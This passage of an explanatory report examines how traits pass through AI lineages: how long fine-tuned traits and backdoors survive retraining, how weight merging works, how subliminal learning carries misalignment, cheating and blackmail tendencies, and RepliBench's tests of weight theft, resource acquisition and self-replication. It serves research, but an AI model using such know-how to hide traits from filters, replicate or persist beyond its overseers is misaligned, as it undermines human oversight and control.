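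In the paper's mathematical model, new training worsens a language model's fit to an earlier dataset at a rate roughly inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If pre-training used 100,000 times as much data as safety training, a small amount of new training would worsen the fit to the safety data about 100,000 times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data. This result applies to one model fitted to all the datasets together, and it depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed. A descendant would normally train only on the new data, so the ratio shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

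The experiments give more modest support. In one, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones and later versions to imitate earlier ones. Going back to an earlier version was easier in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, a typical pair of training errors was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward.

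In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The good behaviour declined quickly at first and then levelled off. Models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but they declined faster and ended up behaving worse. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

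In the backdoor replication, by contrast, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor last longer. The type of later training may explain the difference. Ji and colleagues trained directly against the trait, while the replication trained on helpful answers to ordinary questions, which affected the backdoor only indirectly. Training a descendant to write invoices would usually be closer to the replication. The descendant's training data could still matter in less obvious ways, since *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the spring account to individual examples.

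### Traits from pre-training and traits added late

If pre-training shapes a model more strongly than later training does, a trait from pre-training should be harder to change. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by keeping certain knowledge out of pre-training. They filtered out text related to biological threats, which removed about 8 to 9% of the documents, and then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models did as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects.

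O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the material missing from their earlier training. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens about the subject. By contrast, the researchers report that a few hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards added after pre-training.

A likely reason is that further training has to teach the filtered model the subject from the beginning, while a model with a late safeguard still contains the knowledge and only needs the safeguard removed. The experiment therefore compares missing knowledge with suppressed knowledge, rather than the same trait introduced at two stages of training. The filtered models could also use the missing information when it was included in the prompt. In an agent, a memory file or a web search could supply it.

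Emergent misalignment may also have origins in pre-training. Wang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity in GPT-4o that correspond to villainous or sarcastic characters, which the model had probably learned from pre-training text. Training on insecure code strengthened these patterns. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models and linked them to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Artificially strengthening a single pattern in a normal model caused up to 62% of the model's answers to be misaligned.

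On this account, bad training mostly strengthens a character the model already contained, and good training weakens it again. That would explain why the trait can appear and fade so quickly, and would mean that retraining seldom removes the character itself. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* likewise reports that the mix of pre-training data affects how much misalignment develops later.

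Some late learning does survive further training, however. The researchers who replicated the backdoor also taught Llama 8B the answers to a general-knowledge test and then gave it pirate training, and the model retained most of the answers. Facts like these may need only small changes to the weights, which other training can easily leave intact.

An uncontrolled lineage would almost certainly start from a model that somebody else had pre-trained, since pre-training costs far more than fine-tuning. Its most durable traits would therefore be ones it shared with every other agent on the same base model. Its members would differ mainly because of later, less durable changes.

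### Telling a lost trait from a hidden one

O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which describes fine-tuning as typically adding a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities. The wrapper makes an ability seem changed, but a little relevant training can revive the ability. The return of the backdoor after pirate training fits this description well.

Testing the retrained model's behaviour is therefore not enough to show that a trait is gone. A better test compares how fast the retrained model learns the trait with how fast a model that never had it does. Suppose a fresh copy of the shop agent's base model needs 1,000 examples to learn about kelp. If a descendant that now fails every kelp query needs only 50, much of what its ancestor learned is still in the weights. If it also needs about 1,000, the knowledge is probably gone.

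If the kelp trait is gone, later descendants would have to learn it from scratch. If it is only hidden, one of them might recover it after training on something similar, or show it when a prompt happens to contain the right cue.

### Five rounds of retraining

Suppose the shop agent's descendants form many separate lines, and a certain trait has an 80% chance of surviving each time a line retrains its model. About 33% of the lines (0.8⁵) would still have the trait after five rounds of retraining, and about 1% would after 20.

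This calculation assumes that every line has the same chance of losing the trait in every round, and that a lost trait stays lost. Changing either assumption makes a large difference, even if 80% of lines still have the trait after the first round:

| Assumption | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line keeps the trait with probability 0.8 | 80% | 33% | 1% |
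| Half the lines always keep it, and the others keep it with probability 0.6 | 80% | 54% | 50% |
| Lines keep it with probability 0.8, and lines without it regain it with probability 0.1 | 80% | 45% | 33% |

The second row is plausible because some versions of a trait are more durable than others. In the backdoor experiments, the same behaviour disappeared from one Llama model but survived everything tried on another. Lines with a less durable version lose the trait early, so the lines that still have it are the ones least likely to lose it. The third row allows for hidden traits that come back.

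The losses may not be independent either. If all the lines download the same popular dataset for a round of retraining, the trait might survive in nearly all of them or in almost none. In the extreme case, where all the lines keep or lose the trait together, there is a 33% chance that every line still has it after five rounds and a 67% chance that none does. The average is the same as in the first row.

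## Evolutionary model merging: combining weights from two lineages

Model merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, without training on data. It can bring in what another lineage has learned, whereas retraining can preserve or erase what a lineage has already learned. For example, if one line of shop agents has trained its model to find customers and another has trained the same base model to write invoices, a descendant could get both skills through merging. The parents can contribute adapters, which are easier to send, or their full weight files.

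### Task vectors

A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus its base model's weights, so it records everything that fine-tuning changed. The simplest merge adds the parents' task vectors to the base:

*merged* = *base* + *λ*₁*τ*₁ + *λ*₂*τ*₂

Here *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ are the task vectors, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how strongly each one counts. In a model with only three weights, the sums might look like this:

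| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Customer model | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Invoice model | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Customer task vector | +0.4 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Invoice task vector | 0 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Merged, both *λ* = 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Merged, both *λ* = 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.85 | 0.6 |

At full strength, the merged model keeps the customer model's change to weight 1 and the invoice model's change to weight 2. The parents' changes to weight 3 have opposite signs, so they partly cancel and leave +0.2. At half strength, the result is the plain average of the parents, and every change shrinks.

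The TIES method reduces such conflicts. It discards the smallest changes, picks the direction with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. For weight 3, it would keep the customer model's change of +0.6 and drop the invoice model's change of −0.4. Another method, DARE, sets a random share of the changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it drops half of them, it doubles the others.

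### Sakana AI's search for a recipe

Choosing these settings by hand takes much trial and error. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, used an evolutionary algorithm to set them. To build a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese, the team at Sakana AI merged three descendants of the open-weight model Mistral-7B. Shisa Gamma was good at Japanese, while WizardMath and Abel were good at maths in English.

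The search varied two numbers for each parent: the strength of its task vector and the share of its changes to keep. The CMA-ES algorithm tried a batch of settings, then drew the next batch mostly from values near the best ones. It tested 1,000 merges on 1,069 Japanese translations of school maths problems and kept the best. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The researchers then tested the best merge on 250 other problems.

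| Model | Maths in Japanese | General Japanese tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6% | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4% | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| Merge with standard settings (TIES and DARE) | 35.2% | 66.3 |
| WizardMath with an adapter trained on the 1,069 problems | 43.2% | 55.9 |
| Merge with evolved settings | 52.0% | 70.5 |

The merged model solved some problems that none of its three parents had solved. Whether this is a new ability depends on what counts as one ability, but it seems fairer to say that the merge joined two existing skills that neither WizardMath nor Shisa Gamma could use together. WizardMath scored 83.2% on similar problems in English, so it already had the mathematical skill, and Shisa Gamma supplied the Japanese. In a related experiment with larger models, the maths parent sometimes reasoned correctly but in English, which counted as a failure. Joining the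 skills is still valuable to a lineage, because an agent may need both at once to serve a customer.

The evolved strengths added up to nearly 2 instead of 1, so the best merge amplified its parents' changes rather than averaging them. But the merge scored lower than Shisa Gamma, 65.7 against 72.1, on one of the nine Japanese tests, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

In this search, only the recipes evolved. Every candidate was a new merge of the same three models, and no merged model became a parent of the next batch. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a similar search for maths models in Japanese, Romanian, German and Dutch, with 25 recipes in each population and only seven iterations.

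### Models that compete and choose mates

In a later Sakana system, merged models could become parents. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) kept an archive of models and repeatedly merged two of them. Each merge used a random split point in the list of weights. If the mix was 70% parent A and 30% parent B before that point, it was 30% A and 70% B after it. The child joined the archive if it outperformed the worst model there.

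Two further rules kept the archive varied. First, the models that solved a test problem had to share a limited number of points for it. If a problem was worth one point, ten models that solved it might get a tenth each, while a model that solved it alone would get the whole point. A model with a rare skill could therefore survive even if its overall score was mediocre. Second, the system picked the first parent for its score under this rule, and favoured a second parent that did well on problems the first one got wrong.

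Abrantes and colleagues merged a maths model with a model that could shop on a simulated website, both built on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights:

| Model | Maths | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths parent | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping parent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Merged, full method | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| Merged without mate choice | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |

The child had a higher average score than either parent, but its maths score was nearly half lower than the maths parent's. Selecting on the average allows this loss, which would be bad for an agent that earned its income from maths. Mate choice added about half a point in this test, less than the variation between runs, although Abrantes and colleagues call it crucial. It helped more clearly when they merged small networks that recognised handwritten digits.

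An ordinary genetic algorithm did worse, averaging about 60, and its archive collapsed onto a single solution. Merging makes the members of a population more alike, so after a while there is less left to combine. Random mutation could supply new differences, but Abrantes and colleagues left it out of the language-model experiment because they considered it ineffective in large models. (Gan and Isola's results with random changes to Qwen models suggest that this may be too pessimistic.)

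### Populations of merged models in 2026

Researchers have since explored several ways to produce more varied offspring. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) draws a random strength for each parent's task vector, then scales the two strengths to add up to 1, so draws of 1.2 and 0.8 become 0.6 and 0.4. This prevents extreme values but rules out the amplification that worked best in Sakana's 2024 search. Other methods add random noise to a merged model, since averaging alone can't produce weights outside the range between the parents. *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* also tested evolutionary search over how a model chooses among its adapters, in an artificial setting. The search helped only when the adapters already suited the task. Otherwise it did no better than ordinary training, and sometimes worse.

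*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies population genetics to models that merge and retrain over generations. One idea it uses is the Fisher–Muller effect, in which sex can combine useful mutations from different individuals in one descendant, while an asexual population has to wait until a single line acquires them all. In Gilestro's experiments, merged language-model specialists outperformed every parent with every random seed tested.

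Gilestro also revives the engineer Fleeming Jenkin's objection to Darwin that if offspring were averages of their parents, a rare useful trait would be halved at every cross and soon disappear. Gilestro found this problem when a child learned from the average of its parents' outputs, but not when it kept each parent's strongest contribution. Averaging weights involves similar arithmetic. If the customer model's descendants merged at half strength five times with partners that lacked its training, only 1/32 of the original change, or about 3%, would remain. Larger strengths or a method like TIES could prevent this, but the agent would have to decide which changes were worth keeping.

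### Why the parents need a common ancestor

Merging adds up the weights in matching positions, so the models need matrices of the same size. A model with 27 billion weights can't be merged this way with one that has 7 billion. Even two models of the same design usually can't be merged if their developers trained each one from scratch.

The units inside a neural network have no natural order. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the network's answers. Separately trained networks therefore use different units for similar functions. Unit 7 might respond to prices in one model and to dates in the other, and averaging their weights may produce a unit that responds to neither. Fine-tuned versions of one base model mostly keep its arrangement, which is why merging them can work. Some methods try to reorder one model's units to match the other's before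 merging. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes one such method from 2024.

Models with a common ancestor may not merge well if they have changed too much since. Abrantes and colleagues cite evidence that long, divergent training makes merging impractical. But Shisa Gamma was built on a version of Mistral further trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, and it merged well once the search kept a large share of its changes. Gilestro's experiments may explain why. In them, lineages lost the ability to merge when they had learned conflicting conventions, but not when they had only drifted apart. For example, if one line of shop agents used the code "R" for a refund and another used it for a repeat order, no average of their models could use "R" correctly for both. Such conflicts did not arise by themselves in the experiments, so it isn't known how often they would in practice.

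Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and stack layers from different models. In principle, the models don't need a common ancestor. But when Akiba and colleagues stacked layers from two Mistral descendants using a standard recipe, the merged model solved none of the Japanese maths problems. An evolved arrangement, which also rescaled the signals passing between layers, solved 36.4%. They report that this rescaling fails if one of the models has had much more fine-tuning. Lineages with unrelated models could more easily exchange text, or train one model on the other's outputs.

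Abrantes and colleagues suspect that evolution would keep models compatible, because a model that could no longer merge would stop improving and die out. That might hold in their archive, where merging is the only way to produce offspring. But an agent that can copy its weight file can reproduce without merging, so its lineage could still grow after becoming incompatible with all others.

### Whether safety training survives a merge

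The evidence is mixed on whether safety training survives merging. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that ten pairwise merges of five related models still refused nearly all harmful requests when nobody tried to trick them. But *AlignMerge* cites a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues in which popular merging methods produced badly misaligned models from safe parents.

Part of the difference may come from whether the safety training happened in the base model or in the parents. The five related models descended from a base that was already safe. Safety training in the base isn't part of any task vector, so a merge leaves it in place unless the other changes disturb it. If only one parent had received the training, a half-strength merge would keep only half of that change. If both had received it separately, their changes might add up or conflict. Nobody seems to have tested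 this explanation directly, but it fits Zhou and Rodolà's adapter mixtures, in which misalignment persisted much more when both parents had it.

Merging can also pass on traits that nobody selected for. In another experiment, Abrantes and colleagues merged four image generators and scored the offspring only on Japanese prompts. The best model still understood English, which three of its parents had mainly used. An unwanted habit could survive the same way if the agent's tests didn't check for it.

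### The comparison with gene transfer in bacteria

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published an article on AI systems that could undergo Darwinian evolution. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they compare AI systems that borrow useful code with bacteria that acquire resistance genes from other lineages. They also discuss model merging as a way to recombine useful changes. The bacterial comparison fits borrowed code much better than it fits merging.

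In horizontal gene transfer, a bacterium typically receives a short piece of DNA and keeps nearly all of its own genome. The donor can be a very distant relative. *Ancient horizontal gene transfer and the last common ancestors* describes worms that use enzymes to feed on plants, and the genes for those enzymes came from bacteria. A skill file spreads in much the same way, because an agent running on Qwen can use a script that an agent running on Claude wrote.

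Merging usually involves entire sets of weights from close relatives, so it is more like sexual recombination, which is how Gilestro treats it. In this analogy, separately trained base models resemble different species. The likeness isn't exact either, because a child normally gets each copy of a gene whole from one parent, whereas a merge can blend every weight. A merged model can also have three or more parents, and one parent can be an ancestor of another. In a population that Gilestro followed for six generations, merging a model with its own ancestor always worked better than merging it with a contemporary.

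Moving a working part of one network into another would be closer to gene transfer between bacteria. In *Masinate arengus ilmnevad bioloogialaadsed nähtused*, the Estonian commentator Port writes that the MIT researchers who had GPT-6 Astra edit a smaller model want to study such transplants. Their published experiment only repaired a fault in the smaller model and did not transfer a function from another model.

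*The Turbulent Network Dynamics of Microbial Evolution* explains that gene transfer and sex can both replace damaged genes with working ones and so prevent mutational meltdown, which wiped out many of Hintze's populations. Merging could likewise help a lineage that had lost a skill through retraining, if a compatible relative still had it. But a lineage that had saved its old weights could go back to them instead.

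### What two uncontrolled lineages would need

Two lineages could merge only if at least one had access to the other's weights. An agent that rents its model has no weights to share. If two agents had their own copies of the shop agent's model, one could send the other its whole weight file, or only an adapter if that holds all the changes. The receiving agent would also have to trust the file, since a defective or malicious one could ruin the merge.

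The easiest partner would be another branch of the same lineage, or a published model with the same base. Close relatives are more likely to be compatible, but each is less likely to have skills the other lacks. One of Gilestro's formulas measures this effect. Suppose each of two models has a 50% chance of having a certain rare skill. At least one of them will have it 75% of the time if those chances are independent, but only 55% of the time if the correlation between them is 0.8.

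Merging weights takes little computation, but finding a good recipe may take much more. The simplest version of TIES, with standard settings, cut the score on Japanese maths to 4.4%, worse than any of the three parents. Sakana's 2024 search avoided such failures by grading more than a million answers, and each run of the 2025 language-model experiment used four data-centre GPUs for about a day. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose each new trial, can find competitive recipes with far fewer tests.

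An agent could also try several recipes and keep its old model if none did better. Trying five strengths for each of two task vectors would produce 25 merges, which would take just over four hours to test at ten minutes each. As with fine-tuning, these quick tests would probably miss side effects like carelessness with passwords.

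## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through training data

Distillation trains a student model only on a teacher model's outputs, so unlike merging, it doesn't require access to another model's weights. Hintze used distillation to train a child model from random weights, which was slow and lost much of the parent's knowledge. A student that starts from a working model has far less to learn, but it can pick up traits from the teacher that nobody meant to pass on.

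### Learning from answers or from probabilities

A student can imitate its teacher's finished answers or match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Anyone who can read an agent's messages has the answers, but getting the probabilities normally requires running the teacher or using a service that reveals them.

A model's probabilities carry much more information per example than its answers alone. Suppose an ordinary model has a 2.0% chance of continuing a list with the number 384, and a model with a preference for owls has a 2.2% chance. The probabilities show this difference in a single example, but someone who saw only the answers would need roughly 20,000 of them to be fairly sure the difference wasn't luck.

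In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) had student models write short texts and then trained them on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A few hundred different texts, each used several times, passed on about 90% as much of the teacher's preference for its favourite animal as 20,000 texts did.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a student model can acquire a trait that its teacher's answers don't show. In their main experiment, they told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer that wasn't a plain list in the required format, then fine-tuned the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.

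Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, in tests with GPT-4.1, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Both groups trained on numbers, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the difference.

Code and step-by-step maths reasoning also passed on traits. Misalignment could be passed on too. One teacher had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and students trained on its numbers gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on maths reasoning also became misaligned, although the researchers had kept only correct answers whose reasoning looked harmless. Students of well-behaved teachers did not become misaligned.

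Cloud and colleagues also looked for the traits in the data. They asked language models to classify the data, put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would detect anything, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the traits.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. Most pairs of different GPT models didn't show the effect either. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version.

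### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this pattern. Gradient descent, the usual training method, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the teacher and student started from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any teacher output, whatever its subject, moves the student towards the teacher.

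A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. The model's answer to a number question is *a* + *b*, and its fondness for owls is *a*. The teacher and student both start with each weight at 1. Owl training raises the teacher's *a* to 1.4, so the teacher now answers 2.4, while the student still answers 2. Training the student to answer 2.4 raises both its weights equally, to 1.2, because both contribute equally to the answer. The student has gained half of the teacher's extra fondness for owls without seeing a question about them.

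A different student starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 and answers 3. Learning to answer 2.4 lowers both weights by 0.3, and its fondness for owls falls to 0.7. When the two models share a starting point, any difference between their answers comes from the teacher's extra training. If their starting points differ, most of the difference between their answers may be unrelated to owls.

The theorem covers a single small step, while real training takes hundreds or thousands. A student can also move towards the teacher overall without acquiring every trait. In the first example, the student's *b* moved away from the teacher's. The theorem therefore makes hidden transfer between closely related models unsurprising, but it can't be used to predict which traits a student will end up with.

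### Skills, a backdoor and cheating

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can also produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complicated ones, again with a teacher and student from the same base model:

| Trait | What the student trained on | For comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% (untrained model) | 59.8% | 95.2% |
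| Answering in French if the prompt has a female name | 90,000 number lists, with probabilities | 0.0% (male names) | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Trying to cheat at chess | 100,000 number lists, with probabilities | 10.9% (untrained model) | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The French habit is a small backdoor, so the student had to learn both the behaviour and its trigger from data that contained neither. In the chess test, the model plays against an opponent it can beat only by tampering with the game. Students of unmodified or randomly modified teachers cheated no more often than the untrained model.

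Students learned much more when they had access to the teacher's probabilities. Without them, a student needed 4.5 million number lists to learn the French habit, and it answered in French at most 17.0% of the time. In another test, the teacher had learned to imitate a small random neural network, a skill that no model could have had beforehand. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated words learned part of this skill, and its answers explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs. A student that saw only the words learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about their content.

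### Disputes over when it happens

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. They concluded that the effect depends on low-rank adapters. It was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute that conclusion. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, which was too low for the smallest adapters. With a suitable rate for each rank, students with the smallest adapters picked up the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 lists, training all the weights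 also worked well. Repeating a small dataset 40 times worked much less well than adding new examples.

Adapters seem to absorb hidden traits from the least data. This is a problem for an agent that wants to avoid picking up traits, because it would probably train an adapter to save memory.

Nief and colleagues also found that a student trained with a system prompt calling it ChatGPT named wolves as its favourite animal 97.9% of the time under that prompt, but only 0.9% of the time under Qwen's usual prompt. This could matter more for inheritance, because a descendant with a rewritten prompt might carry such a trait without showing it. Feng and colleagues found that direct questions can also miss a trait, because some students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but kept mentioning the teacher's favourite in everyday answers.

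### How numbers could carry a preference

One explanation involves steering vectors, fixed patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. A prompt about owls has a similar effect inside the teacher, and the student may learn to reproduce that effect because it helps predict the teacher's numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation by reporting that steering couldn't make the model prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and that number lists didn't pass on those preferences either.

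That explanation is probably incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on the random-network task. The vector matched the student on ordinary inputs but did much worse on inputs halfway between them, so the student had learned something broader.

The link between owls and particular numbers may be an accident of a model's weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) tested this by adding the same random noise to the teacher and student, which should create more of these accidental links, and found that transfer became substantially stronger.

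Tang and colleagues found that the frequency of each number can be enough to pass on a trait. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. In small Pythia models, these lists kept 40 to 92% of the effect. In OLMo models, they kept only 5 to 36%. In earlier experiments, shuffling the numbers from larger chat models had removed most of the effect. The signal apparently takes different forms in different models.

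### Transfer between different base models

The same researchers also tested whether a shared base model is strictly necessary. They trained many students on number lists and counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student:

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
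| Same initial weights, different order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer occurred in every row, so neither a shared base model nor shared initial weights is necessary. But the effect was usually tiny between unrelated models, and the medians leave out failed runs. The second row suggests that sharing the random weights from before pre-training isn't enough for strong transfer. Two agents are close relatives in this sense when they run on the same pre-trained model.

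Access to the teacher's next-token probabilities narrowed the gap. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. However, the teacher ranked words related to its favourite animal among its ten most likely next tokens over 100 times as often as an ordinary model did, even though no animal appeared in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the training signal, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Much of this transfer was therefore ordinary learning from probabilities that readers of the text don't normally see.

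### Traits that leak through ordinary text

Natural text can carry a trait in many more ways than numbers can. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a strong preference for one animal paraphrased existing text. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

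Feng and colleagues describe a related effect, phantom transfer, which Draganov and colleagues discovered. For example, a teacher that likes the United Kingdom answers ordinary questions, and filters remove any answer that refers to the country. Students trained on the remaining answers can still pick up the preference, even if they come from other model families. Later work found faint traces of the preference in the answers, which human readers and language models could often identify. Such traces would explain why the student and teacher don't need to be from the same model family.

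In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on another Gemini model's answers to 10,000 general prompts. It acquired that model's tendencies to doubt that the year was 2026 and to blackmail someone in a contrived test. Answers from other companies' models to the same prompts didn't have this effect. Removing the prompts that mentioned dates, or those that involved roleplay, barely helped, but it did help to replace the Gemini answers to those prompts with another model's answers.

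*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reports similar effects between model families. In a test of whether models would blackmail someone, Gemma 4 did so in nearly every run. Training on Gemma's answers to 20,000 general prompts raised the blackmail rate of Nvidia's Nemotron from about 5% to 26%. The rate stayed at 26% when Conmy deleted the 844 prompts related to roleplay, but fell to 8.7% when a Qwen model answered them instead.

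In another experiment, after training on Qwen's answers, a Llama model denied about 35% of the documented facts in questions on subjects that are sensitive in China, up from 1%. Before the training, Conmy had removed every answer that a classifier flagged as related to those subjects, but there were only four out of 20,000.

Some traits didn't transfer. The blackmail habit didn't appear in a smaller Qwen base model, and an attempt with a small Llama model seems to have failed more because the model couldn't follow the test than because nothing transferred. It's also unclear whether the successful transfers came from subliminal signals or from mild versions of the habit that the filters missed, though a lineage would inherit the habit either way.

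### What a lineage could inherit this way

Suppose the shop agent fine-tunes its model on another agent's sales emails because that agent sells more. If the emails contain false promises, the shop agent may learn to make false promises too, even if the two agents run on different base models. If they run on the same base model, the shop agent may also pick up habits that don't appear in the emails. This horizontal transmission can happen without either agent intending it or knowing about it.

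Traits can also pass vertically. If an agent lost its fine-tuned weights, it could download the original model again and train it on its own saved messages. Teacher and student would then share a base model, and hidden traits pass on best when they do.

Subliminal learning copies traits much less faithfully than copying a weight file does. In Dubiński and colleagues' tests, the student gained about half of its teacher's improvement in letter counting and a quarter of its French habit. If each later student also kept a quarter of its teacher's rate, the habit would fall from 95.5% to below 2% by the third student. A student can also end up with a related trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 traits and found that related ones tended to shift together, and that some traits were passed on much more strongly than others.

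A trait only has to pass through training data once to enter a lineage. After that, the agent can copy its weight file or adapter, and its descendants inherit the trait exactly.

### Small amounts of public text

Unlike these students, an agent that only reads other agents' posts online doesn't change its weights. Cloud and colleagues found that a model with the examples in its prompt couldn't reliably detect the teacher's trait, so reading alone probably isn't enough for the kind of transfer they studied. An agent can still copy advice that a post states openly.

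Even an agent that trains on public posts would have worse data than the students had, because the posts would not include probabilities and would come from many authors with different traits and base models. Google DeepMind researchers mixed answers from two sources at random and found that doubts about the date increased steadily with the share of Gemini answers. If that pattern is general, a trait found in 1% of the posts would have little effect.

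In the same experiments, however, using Gemini's answers for just 89 of the 10,000 prompts increased blackmail. All 89 were safety prompts that at least one of the models had refused to answer. A few posts of the right kind might therefore have more effect than thousands of others, and an agent would have trouble recognising them.

The amount of text needed is probably a real obstacle to passing on traits through hidden signals in text without such clues. Both Nief and colleagues and Feng and colleagues used at least 10,000 lists from a single teacher in their main experiments. The OpenClaw agents on Moltbook had about 400 sessions each in a week. If every session produced one usable post, an agent would take about 25 weeks to write 10,000. A thousand agents could write that many in a few hours, but their posts would carry a common signal only if the agents shared the trait and the base model,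 as copies in the same lineage might.

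## RepliBench and the Hugging Face incident: inherited money, credentials and servers

A parent agent can leave its copies money, account access or a running server as well as files. Such resources are an ecological inheritance, like the beavers' dam. Suppose the shop agent makes two copies of itself with the same weights, prompt and memory files. One starts on a server with three months' rent paid, and the other starts on a borrowed machine that its owner will switch off on Friday. The first can start copying itself at once, but the second has to find money and a new machine within days and may well leave no descendants.

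### What replication needs besides the agent

*RepliBench*, a set of tests the UK AI Security Institute released in 2025, divides replication into four abilities. The last column below shows what a copy could skip if its parent had left it the right resource.

| Ability | Example task | Results in 2025 | What an inheritance could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights from a protected server | Trouble with the more realistic defences | The whole task, if the copy receives the weights or rents a model |
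| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, pass an identity check | Good at using cloud providers' websites and sending cryptocurrency, but no success at the identity check | Signing up and earning the first payment |
| Replicating onto new machines | Set up a copy that can then set up another | Often failed | Finding and preparing a machine |
| Persistence | Build a system for directing many machines | Often failed | Regaining access that the parent already had |

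The Institute tested seven leading models on 20 groups of tasks. The best model scored above 50% in 15 groups, and in nine when only the hardest versions counted. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. This is generous, because an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Such a low success rate may be enough for an agent with money to keep trying, but not for one that can afford only one attempt.

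None of the models could pass the identity check, but a copy that inherits a verified account wouldn't have to. A single account, opened by a human or by a model that passed the check, could serve many descendants.

An agent that copies only its files, as an OpenClaw agent could, needs a paid account with a model provider instead of the model's weights. RepliBench's task of making a copy that can copy itself again includes running a model on the new machine, so an agent that scores low on it might still be able to copy itself by copying only its files.

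The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later scores for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running.

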